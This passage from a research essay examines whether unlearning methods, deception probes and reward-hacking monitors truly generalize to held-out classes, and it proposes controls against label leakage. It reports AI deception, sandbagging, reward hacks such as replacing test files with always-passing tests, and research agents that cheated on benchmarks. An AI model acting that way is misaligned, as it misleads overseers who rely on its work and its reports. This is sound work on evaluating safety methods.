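This attack deliberately reteaches the subject, so it does not need independent facts. It measures how quickly the model learns, and the two filtered models show how long that takes when a model starts with little knowledge of biology. The model unlearned with RMU took far less time, which suggests that it still stored much of what it had seemed to forget.

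SGTM left the model slightly worse at predicting general text, and a weaker model might also relearn more slowly. Shilov and colleagues therefore stopped training the filtered models early, when they were equally weak, and fine-tuned those too. In the later stages of fine-tuning, SGTM's relearning matched that of the weakened model trained without biology articles. SGTM's slight lead over that filter in the table may therefore come from the model being weaker overall, but its large lead over RMU does not.

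### Why random gaps do not make a held-out class

SGTM also works when many labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left a chosen share of the Spanish text unlabeled, as an imperfect classifier might.

To measure how much Spanish the model still learned, they trained ordinary models on all of the English and varying amounts of Spanish. They then found the amount that gave the same performance as SGTM. They call the ratio leakage, meaning knowledge that reaches the kept parameters (label leakage is a different problem):

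leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabeled Spanish tokens in SGTM's training

When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabeled, SGTM's training data included 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After deletion, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, and was lower in larger models. If a developer instead drops the labeled text before training, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from the remaining Spanish.

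This is good evidence that SGTM tolerates missing labels. But when 20% of the Spanish was unlabeled, about 576 million tokens of it still had labels. The missing labels were random, so the labeled text had the same words, grammar and kinds of story as the unlabeled text. Like the unlabeled forest stories in Cloud and colleagues' experiment, the unlabeled Spanish belonged to a class that also had labeled examples in training.

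To hold out a class, the developer must choose which text to leave unlabeled based on its content. For example, the developer could label all the Spanish text and leave a third language, such as Portuguese, entirely unlabeled. If deleting the reserved parameters also removed much of the model's knowledge of Portuguese, SGTM would have generalized from Spanish to Portuguese.

The Wikipedia experiment comes somewhat closer, because the gaps in its labels were not random. Each article had one subject label, so biology in an article about medicine or chemistry went unlabeled. SGTM's model was worse at biology than both filtered models, even the one trained without those related subjects, so it seems to have kept little of the unlabeled biology.

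However, Shilov and colleagues measured this on articles labeled as biology, a class that was labeled throughout training. To test a held-out class, they could leave every article about plants unlabeled and measure the finished model's knowledge of plants. An ordinary model trained on the same plant articles, but no other biology articles, would show how much knowledge to expect if the labels affected only the articles that carried them.

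## Do probes and lie detectors recognize kinds of deception they were not trained on?

Researchers have trained many probes to detect when a language model is lying, and they usually test them on lies that were not in the training data. As in the unlearning tests, the training and test examples can share features other than the one researchers want to measure. If every lie in both sets follows the same kind of prompt, a probe that detects only that kind of prompt will appear to detect deception.

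### A perfect score on new topics

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe to separate lies from honest answers by the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The questions covered 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two.

Nyoma got lies by asking the model to play a fiction game in which the true answer is wrong, and honest answers by asking the question without the game. The test covered a different subject from training but used the same fiction game, and Nyoma warns that the probe may have learned to recognize this template rather than deception.

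The table shows how two ideal detectors would score on three possible tests. One detects deception and the other detects the template.

| Test | Deception detector | Template detector |
|---|---|---|
| Lies with the template, honest answers without it | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lies and honest answers both with the template | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Lies without the template, honest answers with it | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Both detectors get a perfect score on Nyoma's test, which is in the top row. The test in the middle row would distinguish between them. It needs honest answers from inside the fiction game, for example in a story where the facts match reality.

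The hacks in *Terminal Wrench* could allow the same mistake, because the agents that wrote them were given a hacking prompt that the agents that produced the clean transcripts did not receive.

Nyoma also elicited lies with a bluffing game, in which the model has to make a user believe something false. Probes trained on one game and tested on the other had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within a model family, and 0.821 when the model family changed too. This is good evidence that the probes did not rely only on the wording of the fiction game, but a probe that recognizes any request for a falsehood would also do well on this test.

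The prompts that asked for lies were also longer, so Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts to make the lengths equal. Probes still transferred between two of the three model families, but the AUROC of a probe trained on Qwen and tested on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma found that Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the filler and treats the Phi-3 result as unresolved.

### A probe trained on instructions to lie

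Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported some of the strongest results, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They instructed Llama 3.3 70B to be either honest or dishonest, inserted true statements as its responses, and trained a probe to tell the two instructions apart. The probe had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging.

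Generalizing to role-play scenarios is more impressive than generalizing to a new subject, because the scenarios look nothing like the short factual statements used in training. But the training and test sets may still share a clue to the label. In training, both classes used the same statements, so only the instruction determined the label. In the role-play scenarios, a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone, so the scenario can also reveal the label.

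von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested what happens when the prompt is no longer a clue. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half of them from personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In one test, the false answers followed a persona prompt and the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt. In the other, both kinds of answer followed the persona prompt.

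The table shows the AUROC of six probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Did the prompt reveal the label in training? | Different prompts in the test | Same prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | Yes | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | Yes | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be truthful (Goldowsky-Dill) | Yes | 0.941 | 0.819 |
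| True and false answers to the same prompt (DolusChat) | No | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| True and false statements in a chat | No | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| The same statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | No | 0.980 | 0.976 |

On the first test, all six probes would have looked good to a developer. On the second, scores fell by 0.12 to 0.57 for the probes whose training prompts had revealed the label, and hardly fell for the others. Two probes scored below 0.5, which means they rated true answers as more deceptive than false ones.

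The training prompts do not fully explain the drop. An older probe was built from nearly the same instructions and statements as the one in the second row, but its score fell only from 0.921 to 0.824. The second test also changes more than the prompt, because a true answer from a flat-earther is unlikely and goes against the instructions.

von Klinski and colleagues therefore tested obedience separately. In one example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, which means that they tended to rate the correct answer as the deceptive one. The DolusChat probe had the lowest score, 0.032, although it did well on the personas. A probe can therefore depend on a shortcut in one setting and do well in another.

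Von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe in the bottom row after seeing how the others failed. Its extra training questions resemble the persona test, because both have a prompt that calls for a false answer. Its score of 0.976 shows that better training data can remove a known shortcut, but it is weaker evidence about shortcuts nobody has found yet. On another model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the team's tests for shortcuts almost perfectly but still scored 0.171 on personas with the same prompt.

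### Training on one kind of deception and testing on another

A more direct test is to train a probe on one of Apollo's three datasets and test it on the other two. In 2026, a researcher did this with five models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 on the other two datasets.

Only 11 of the 30 results were below 0.5, but some were far below, so a mean close to 0.5 does not show that the probes were guessing. All five probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.157 and 0.273, which means they usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones. The role-play examples are free-form conversations and the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned features of the format that relate to deception differently in the two datasets.

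This does not overturn Apollo's results for the 70-billion-parameter model, because the smaller models were run on responses that the larger one had written, and the probes were trained on different data. But Kirch and colleagues found a similar weakness in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*. They tested probes for eight behaviors, and the deception probes' performance fell the most when the data's domain changed.

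Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, ran a larger test with fine-tuned language models instead of probes. They collected about 200,000 labeled examples in 12 settings. Depending on the setting, models stated falsehoods under pressure, denied abilities they had, agreed with a mistaken user, or gave a false account of how they had reached an answer. The researchers identified lies by asking each question neutrally, then checking whether the model contradicted its answer under pressure.

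Fine-tuning Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" on half of a set of lie types raised their AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, which were not used in training, the AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model.

Even that score may overstate how well the detectors would do on a truly new kind of lie, because some of the types are similar. A detector trained on models that denied an ability in an ASCII (plain-text) task also worked well on models that deliberately played bad chess, and both lies involve pretending to be less capable. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did. A stricter split would put all the lies about ability in either the training set or the test set.

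GPT-5 reviewed examples of every type of deception, with full information about each task, and changed about 25% of the original labels. A detector trained on half of the types could therefore learn GPT-5's labeling patterns and apply them to the other half, which the test would count as transfer.

Mistakes in the labels can also lower the score. If a share *e* of the labels in each class is wrong at random, the best AUROC that a perfect detector can expect is:

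maximum AUROC = 1 − *e*

If a quarter of the labels were wrong, the highest possible score would be 0.75, about what the detectors scored on new types of deception. But they scored 0.95 on familiar types, which they could not have done if more than about 5% of those labels were wrong at random. If more were wrong, the mistakes must have followed patterns that a detector could learn. For example, the original labels counted many random changes of answer as sycophancy. It is unclear how many mistakes remained after GPT-5's review. A person checked at most ten examples of each type and agreed with GPT-5 on 60% to 100% of them, depending on the type.

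When Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on several types of lie together, the detectors got no better at recognizing the types left out. They improved only on the types in the training data, and most of that improvement came in the first 400 examples.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) seems to conflict with this, since it reports that a probe trained on all of the paper's datasets at once worked well on all of them. But that test held out new examples rather than a kind of lie, so it shows that a single probe can fit many kinds when it has labels for each one. When probes were trained on only one dataset, transfer was uneven. Probes for five types of truth worked on each other's data, but a probe trained on sycophancy failed on those five types, and a probe trained on another kind of lie ranked their examples backwards, with an AUROC of about 0.28.

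### Lies that nobody requested

Researchers asked for most of these lies. Others are off-policy, meaning that the tested model did not write them. Either way, a probe may learn features that lies in ordinary use do not have.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of who wrote the answers. Its main dataset, DolusChat, has 65,000 scenarios in which an AI system knows something sensitive, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. People or other models wrote these answers, and the tested model also wrote its own version of both.

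A probe trained on prewritten answers worked well on other prewritten answers, but not on the model's own. On an 8-billion-parameter model, with the threshold set low enough to catch nearly all lies, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful answers. On a 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on the model's own answers also raised many false alarms on prewritten ones.

The same source supplied both truths and lies here, so knowing who wrote an answer could not reveal the label, unlike in the experiment with vampires and werewolves. The probes worked less well on unfamiliar writing. A change of writer in a held-out test can therefore hide real transfer to a new class. The safest comparison changes the kind of lie but keeps the writer the same.

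Hollinsworth and colleagues found a larger gap between lies the model told on instruction and lies it told spontaneously. For the 70-billion-parameter model, only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive test answers were spontaneous.

| Lies in the test | AUROC, 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| All lies together | 0.98 |
| Spontaneous lies, probe trained on the model's own answers | 0.72 |
| Spontaneous lies, probe trained on prewritten answers | 0.53 |

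The researchers compared each spontaneous lie with a truthful answer to the same scenario. At the threshold they used in practice, the probe flagged 2% of these lies.

The overall score hides this failure because it is a weighted average. When a probe has to separate two kinds of lie from the same set of honest answers:

overall AUROC = share of instructed lies × AUROC on instructed lies + share of spontaneous lies × AUROC on spontaneous lies

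A probe that was perfect on instructed lies and at chance on spontaneous ones would score 0.958 × 1 + 0.042 × 0.5, or about 0.98. That equals the reported score, so a probe could achieve it with no ability to detect the rarer, spontaneous lies.

The researchers do not take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle. Several disclosed the sensitive fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so some of the gap may come from harder examples or doubtful labels.

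**Lies that come from training** also differ from lies told on instruction. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
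|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The AUROC of Apollo's probe fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the probe's problem was that its threshold did not suit the new responses.

Cooney and colleagues then tested whether the probes had failed because of the fine-tuning or the kind of lie. They gave the original models the hidden belief about the user's gender in a prompt instead. Apollo's probe still did badly, so it had trouble with this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the fine-tuning caused its earlier failure. Without this comparison, both results would have looked like the same failure to generalize.

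A language model that read the chain of thought did much better on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies where the chain of thought showed the hidden belief, and they acknowledge that this way of choosing test examples favored the detector.

### Choosing a probe after seeing the test

Labels for the held-out class can also leak into the test if the researcher uses them to choose among several probes, even if none of the probes trained on them.

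In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. Some pairs each targeted one of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies. They then compared three ways to choose a probe for ten test sets.

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's original instructions | 0.689 | none |
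| One probe for all ten sets, chosen on a separate sample | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| The best probe for each set, chosen on that set | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The bottom row uses the same labels to choose each probe and to score it, so some of the gain could be luck. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the best of the 16 will score about 0.79 on average. The gain from luck would be smaller in the real experiment, because the probes were scored on the same examples and tended to make the same errors.

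Natarajan and colleagues describe the +0.108 as a ceiling, and they checked that it was not all luck. They chose the best probe on half of each test set and scored it on the other half, where it came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. The choice therefore reflects something real about each test set, but making it requires labeled examples from that set, and a developer who has those can no longer treat the class as held out.

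They also tried choosing probes by type instead of by score. They wrote a new test set for each of the 16 types and used the probe that targeted that type. This probe beat the original instructions in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in eight, where chance would give three. This method is fairer because it needs no test labels. However, the developer has to know in advance what kind of deception to expect, and the probes and tests both came from the same list of types.

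The gain of 0.032 is closer to a held-out result, but the 150 examples used to choose the probe came from three of the ten test sets. One of those sets, AI Liar, has 54 examples according to the paper. If that number includes the 50 used to choose the probe, only four were left for the test.

Cooney and colleagues later tried Natarajan and colleagues' more varied training data on a test not used in the original work. Median balanced accuracy across their models was 0.84 with Apollo's data and 0.81 with the more varied data, though accuracy rose for some models and fell for others.

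**Choosing a layer can leak labels too.** Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt Apollo's probe and found that its training data supported using layer 4 of the model. They used layer 22 instead because it did best on a set of role-play lies, and they describe this choice as consistent with Apollo's procedure. If Apollo chose its layer this way, it used labeled role-play lies to select a probe that it then tested on role-play.

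The choice of layer may matter a great deal. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on Apollo's role-play data and tested it on sandbagging. They used layer 15, which had transferred best between domains in an earlier study, and got an AUROC of 0.606. The researcher who compared Apollo's datasets on smaller models used the same model and datasets, but a layer only about a quarter of the way through the model, and got 0.157. The experiments differ in other details, so the layer may not account for the whole gap.

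Reversing the second probe's scores would raise its result from 0.157 to 0.843, which is better than the first probe's. But only someone with labeled examples of sandbagging would know to reverse them.

Yoo and Skapars show the difference between choosing with and without such labels. They split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and trained probes on only some of them. Every probe's weights came from role-play data alone. The table shows three ways to choose the components.

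| Choice of components | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (full activations) | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| A language model's judgment, using only role-play examples | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Search using labels from the test domain | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Yoo and Skapars call the bottom row an upper bound, because the search used labeled examples of the deception it was supposed to detect. The middle row is much closer to what a developer could achieve without such examples. In that row, most of the improvement remains for insider trading, but three quarters of it disappears for sandbagging, which differs most from role-play.

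## What must a control include before a class counts as held out?

Each leak needs its own remedy. The table lists twelve steps for the hypothetical developer who labels A and holds out C. "Tested" means that a published study has used the step on a similar problem, and "partly tested" means that a study has used something close to it. The other steps are supported only by argument.

| Step | Problem it addresses | Status |
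|---|---|---|
| Count the flags on C throughout training | Mistaken flags | Partly tested |
| Count the responses that contain both A and C | Flags for A that also cover C | Argument |
| Repeat the run with every flag on C removed | Mistaken flags | Partly tested |
| Run with A made impossible | Hacks that compete with or encourage each other | Argument |
| Run with only the flags on C | Not knowing how much the leak explains | Argument |
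| Move the flags on C to random responses | Effects of the number of flags | Partly tested |
| Remove the method's key component | Effects that don't depend on the method | Tested |
| Hold out each class in turn | A class that is unusually easy or hard | Tested |
| Check that C appears and can spread | A class that would have stayed rare anyway | Partly tested |
| Take hacks and clean examples from the same source | Clues from the writer or the prompt | Tested |
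| Score the test with an independent detector | Mistakes shared with the monitor | Tested |
| Fix thresholds and settings without results on C | Choosing models by test results | Tested |

### Counting flags on C

The developer should store every response from the run, along with its training step, whether the monitor flagged it, and any hacks it contains. In an environment with a built-in loophole, a program can identify the hacks.

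The count of flags has to cover the whole training run, because a monitor's performance beforehand doesn't reliably predict how training will turn out. Wong and colleagues compared four judges that did about equally well on a benchmark before training. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. The researchers also tracked the judges' accuracy during training, but they had no held-out class on which to count flags.

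Suppose the monitor flags none of the 20,480 C responses in the earlier worked example. No mistaken flags reached C in that run, but the monitor might still flag C in another run, so it helps to put an upper limit on its flag rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no flags in *n* independent responses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

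For 20,480 responses, the limit is about 3 in 20,480, or 0.015%. The limit is much weaker if the developer has to identify C by hand and can check only a sample.

| C responses checked, with no flags found | Upper limit on the flag rate | Flags this would allow among 20,480 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 61 |
| 20,480 | 0.015% | About 3 |

A sample of 100 is too small to rule out a serious leak. In Yue and Vance's trivia experiment, perhaps 160 mistaken flags were enough to make a model refuse most questions in a class.

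The formula also assumes that each response is an independent test of the monitor. Wong and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt, and responses to the same prompt can be nearly identical. If the 16 responses to a prompt were always either all in C or all outside it, and the monitor gave all 16 the same verdict, the 20,480 responses would count as only 1,280 independent tests, and the limit would rise to about 0.23%.

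If the developer does find flags on C, only the excess over the flag rate on clean responses is a useful signal about C.

Responses that contain both A and C need a separate count, because a flag for A also labels the C in them. The developer should report the flag rate on C with and without these responses.

Removing the flags from these mixed responses leaves some examples of A unlabeled, while dropping the responses from training means that training no longer reinforces C in them. It is better to build an environment in which a response cannot contain both A and C, as in Ward and colleagues' toy sorting task, where the model copied a list either with commas or without.

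### Runs to compare

If the audit finds a leak, the developer needs to know how much of the result the leak explains. The most important comparison is with a second run that uses the true labels to remove every flag on C. Yue and Vance did something similar for trivia questions when they changed a judge's verdicts on 12 answers by hand. The studies of reward hacking discussed above did not include such a run.

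Comparing this run with one that has no monitor can mislead because hacks affect each other. If A earns full reward, it can crowd out C or encourage it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, training a model to game coding tasks raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. A method that stopped the code gaming could prevent this rise without teaching the model anything about sycophancy.

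A better baseline makes A impossible, for example by making the test file read-only. The developer can then compare four runs. The table shows hypothetical rates of C in the finished models.

| | Flags on C removed | Flags on C kept |
|---|---|---|
| A is impossible | 20% | 12% |
| A is possible, and the monitor flags it | 15% | 4% |

The bottom-right run is the original experiment, in which C is 16 percentage points below the baseline in the top left. Labels on A alone lower C by 5 points, and the leaked flags alone lower it by 8. The other 3 points appear only when the model receives both. Only 5 of the 16 points can therefore support a claim about an unlabeled class.

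Gradient routing needs one more run, without a monitor, because A keeps its reward under this method. If C is just as rare in that run, crowding out is enough to explain the result.

**Placing flags at random** tests whether the number of flags matters more than which responses they mark. The developer keeps the flags on A and moves each flag on C to a random response without A from the same training step. The total stays the same, but the moved flags no longer single out C. If C still declines as much, the flags may have damaged the model in general. For a method that uses a direction in the model's activations, the equivalent control is an unrelated direction, such as the one for vampires and werewolves.

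Wong and colleagues came close to this design when they flipped true labels at random to simulate monitors. But they set the monitors' accuracy rather than the number of flags, so the simulated monitors produced many more false positives than the real judge did.

**Removing the key component** shows whether the method itself is responsible for the result. Ward and colleagues removed several parts of GRAFT in the number puzzle. Hacking remained common without routing, so routing was essential to the low hack rate. The anchor updates were not essential to it, since the rate without them was 0.4%, even lower than with the full method. Training only on the anchor task did not teach the model to hack, but it barely improved the model at the puzzle.

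**Holding out each class in turn** guards against a lucky choice of C. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, detectors transferred fairly well between sycophancy and padded answers (AUROC 0.75 to 0.77), but much less well to or from code gaming (0.55 to 0.62). A researcher who held out only one class could have reported good generalization or almost none, depending on whether that class was sycophancy or code gaming.

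*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies the same idea to classifiers that detect malicious prompts. It collected 18 datasets and left out one at a time to test each classifier on unseen data. The researchers merged two datasets with identical system prompts before the test and also checked for near-duplicates across datasets. The developer should likewise merge hacks that differ only in wording, for example by treating emptying the test file and replacing it with a test that always passes as one hack.

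### Could C have spread?

A low rate of C means little if the model never tried C or could not have learned it. The developer should report C's share of responses at each step, including responses written with any temporary parameters switched on.

The run in which A is impossible also tests whether C can spread when nothing discourages it. Ward and colleagues have evidence of such spread in their model for only one of the two hacks their monitor missed. Under a reward penalty, constraint removal spread, but problem substitution, the counterpart of C, made up at most about 2% of responses.

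The comparison run also has to produce a working model, because the rate of C in a broken model is not a useful baseline. Two of Ward and colleagues' three runs without a monitor collapsed, and the models solved far fewer loophole-free puzzles than the original model did.

Training must also last long enough to show whether C emerges. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems reduced hacking, and that when hacking did occur, it started about 70 steps later on average. To check whether the easier problems had only delayed it, they extended those runs from 400 to 800 steps and saw only minor differences. A developer who finds little C at the end of training should also extend the run.

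A small pilot can save much of this effort. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which studies training on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning, recommends fine-tuning a public chat model on synthetic documents first to see whether it can learn the behavior at all. The researchers skipped this step at first and wasted staff and computing time.

They also warn against inferring a behavior from success at a task. Their models got better at coding problems whose reference solutions followed certain held-out rules, but did so by finding workarounds that did not use those rules. The developer should likewise identify C in the responses themselves, not infer it from the reward or the share of problems solved.

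### Sources, scoring and settings

Hacks and clean examples should come from the same models and prompts, in similar proportions. Otherwise, a method can learn to recognize the source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, 11 of the 17 datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so a classifier could predict the label in those datasets by recognizing the dataset. Leaving a dataset out of training removes this shortcut for that dataset. But if it contains only malicious prompts, the test cannot measure how often the classifier wrongly flags similar benign ones.

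The developer should score the test with the program that identifies C in the built environment, if there is one. If the task requires an LLM judge, the judge should not share a model, a prompt or training data with the monitor. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI bodies, recommends comparing an LLM judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. For a held-out test, the sample should come from the finished model, because training can change what hacks look like, and it should include C. In their largest experiment, Ward and colleagues calibrated the judge on 19 known hacks and 150 labeled transcripts.

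NAAIMES also advises evaluators to keep tuning data separate from the data for the final result, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends dividing the test items into three sets: a few for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation.

The developer has to split the data by class, because a random split of items would put examples of the held-out class, C, in the tuning set. In the running example, the developer could label A, choose settings by their effect on B, and test C once at the end. B would then be a validation class, and only C would count as held out. A stricter option is to choose settings using only figures that a developer could see without labels for the hidden hacks, as Ward and colleagues did in the number puzzle.

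Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, show how to enforce such a split. They had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and sycophancy. For each kind, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, while the operating system blocked access to another benchmark that the researchers held out. Each agent had to describe its method and its reasons before seeing any results, and the system then locked the description.

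Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they called it a validation set and ran a separate test in which an automated auditor tried to provoke the misbehavior in conversations. They also note that picking the best of roughly 150 methods inflates its score on the agents' own benchmarks.

Even with these precautions, they found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In ten of them, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 26 it resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score by chance. A human researcher who reruns an experiment with new seeds until C looks low makes the same mistake. Deciding on the number of seeds in advance and reporting all of them prevents this. NAAIMES and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting AI evaluations, both recommend agreeing on the whole research plan before collecting data.

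### Reporting the result

Kapoor and Narayanan, who divide data leakage into eight types, offer the closest model for a report on label leakage. They did not write about monitors, so the right-hand column of the table extends their list to held-out classes.

| Type of data leakage | Counterpart in a test of C |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | The developer reports C from the runs used to develop the method. |
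| Preparing training and test data together | Examples of C help to set the monitor's threshold. |
| Selecting features on the test data | The developer picks a probe or a layer by its score on C. |
| Duplicates | A variant of C appears in training under another name. |
| Features the model should not have | The writer or the prompt reveals which responses are hacks. |
| Training on data from after the test period | The monitor learned from C responses that only a finished run could supply. |
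| Dependence between training and test examples | Labeled and held-out hacks appear in the same responses. |
| A biased test sample | The developer scores only the clearest cases of C. |

Kapoor and Narayanan also designed the model info sheet, a form in which researchers must argue that they kept training and test data separate, that every feature the model uses is legitimate, and that the test set represents what the claim is about. They found that most papers that draw scientific conclusions from machine learning make none of these arguments.

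In the running example, the developer would argue that no flag or choice of settings depended on C, that the method could not identify C from its source, and that C resembles the misbehavior the claim is about. The evidence comes from the audit and the comparison runs.

Along with the form, a developer should publish the flag, class and training step of every response so that others can repeat the count. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an incorrect form can give false assurance, and that nobody can check one without the code and data. They limited their own check of civil-war studies to papers that had published both.

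Recent checklists for AI evaluations mostly address other problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what developers should report about tests of chemical and biological risks. NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments on a draft guide to benchmarks until March 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and a test of C is one of these.

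Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) come closer in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They ask for benchmarks that detect contamination and resist leakage, but they are concerned that a model may have seen the test examples during training. A count of flags on C would be a useful addition to any of these lists.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety results should remain provisional until other teams have tried to break them. In a held-out test, another team could look for forms of C that the published detector misses, or for clues to the source that the developer overlooked.

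### What the protocol costs

The full set of comparisons takes a lot of compute. Each held-out class needs seven runs: the original, one with the flags on C removed, two with A impossible, one without a monitor, one with random flags and one without the method's key component. With three classes and ten seeds, that is 210 runs, though some can serve for more than one class. Toy models like Ward and colleagues' took 1 to 2.5 hours each on one GPU, so 210 runs would take 210 to 525 GPU-hours. On Wong and colleagues' coding task, where a run can take more than 40 hours on one GPU, the total could exceed 8,400 GPU-hours.

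A developer can save money by starting with the audit. If the monitor flags C no more often than clean responses, and A and C never share a response, the runs that measure leaked flags are unnecessary. A monitor with exact rules can guarantee these conditions in advance, as in the number puzzle.

The need for true labels is harder to avoid. *Countdown-Code* compares ways of reducing reward hacking by which true labels each one requires and when. Filtering the fine-tuning data, which requires checking it once before training, kept hacking near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed. A penalty based on true labels requires checking responses throughout training.

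For the audit, people can label a sample of stored responses after the run ends. Removing the flags on C requires a true label for every flagged response before the next update. In practice, only a program can provide labels that quickly, and the experimenter can write one only after building the loophole or at least understanding it completely. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this is why their environments are simpler than most real ones.

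An imperfect detector for C can remove only some of the flags:

remaining flags on C = original flags on C × (1 − detector's recall)

If the monitor flags 1,024 C responses and the detector recognizes 90% of them, about 102 mistaken flags remain. These would probably cluster in the forms of C that the detector misses, so those forms would get more supervision than the others.

### The case for a leaky test

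In practice, a developer who uses a monitor won't remove its flags on unknown misbehavior. One reason to use a general judge is that it will often flag things nobody anticipated. The test with leaked flags may therefore predict the practical benefit better than the clean test, which measures a situation a developer may never face.

Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of leakage supports this objection. They do not count dependence between training and test examples as leakage if the scientific claim is about a setting with the same dependence. So if the claim is about how well a particular monitor and method work together, the monitor's accidental flags belong in the test.

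The protocol also makes experiments more artificial, and lack of realism is already a problem in safety research. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of properties such as deception and reward hacking. None scored highly on whether its findings would apply to real use. For the most dangerous properties, Uuk and colleagues suspect that researchers could not reach a high score without acting irresponsibly.

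This is a good reason to run the leaky test, but not to describe C as unlabeled. The leaky test supports the claim that the method works on a class with partial labels. It predicts the benefit against a new hack only if the monitor flags that hack about as often as it flags C. In the example with four runs, suppose the model later discovers a hack D that is just like C except that the monitor never flags it. The developer should expect the method to lower D by 5 points, not 16.

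D could easily have a lower flag rate than C. The experimenter knew about C and could write a program to recognize it, so C is probably closer to what the monitor's designers had in mind than a hack nobody has thought of would be. Many safety tests have this weakness. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed covered only predefined, known risks.

A developer deciding whether to use a method therefore needs both the leaky result and the monitor's flag rate on the held-out class. The developer can also hold out each class in turn and plot how much it declined against how much more often the monitor flagged it than clean responses. The trend would show how much the overlap adds to the decline, and its value where the flag rates are equal would estimate the method's effect on a class without labels. With only three classes, that estimate would be rough.
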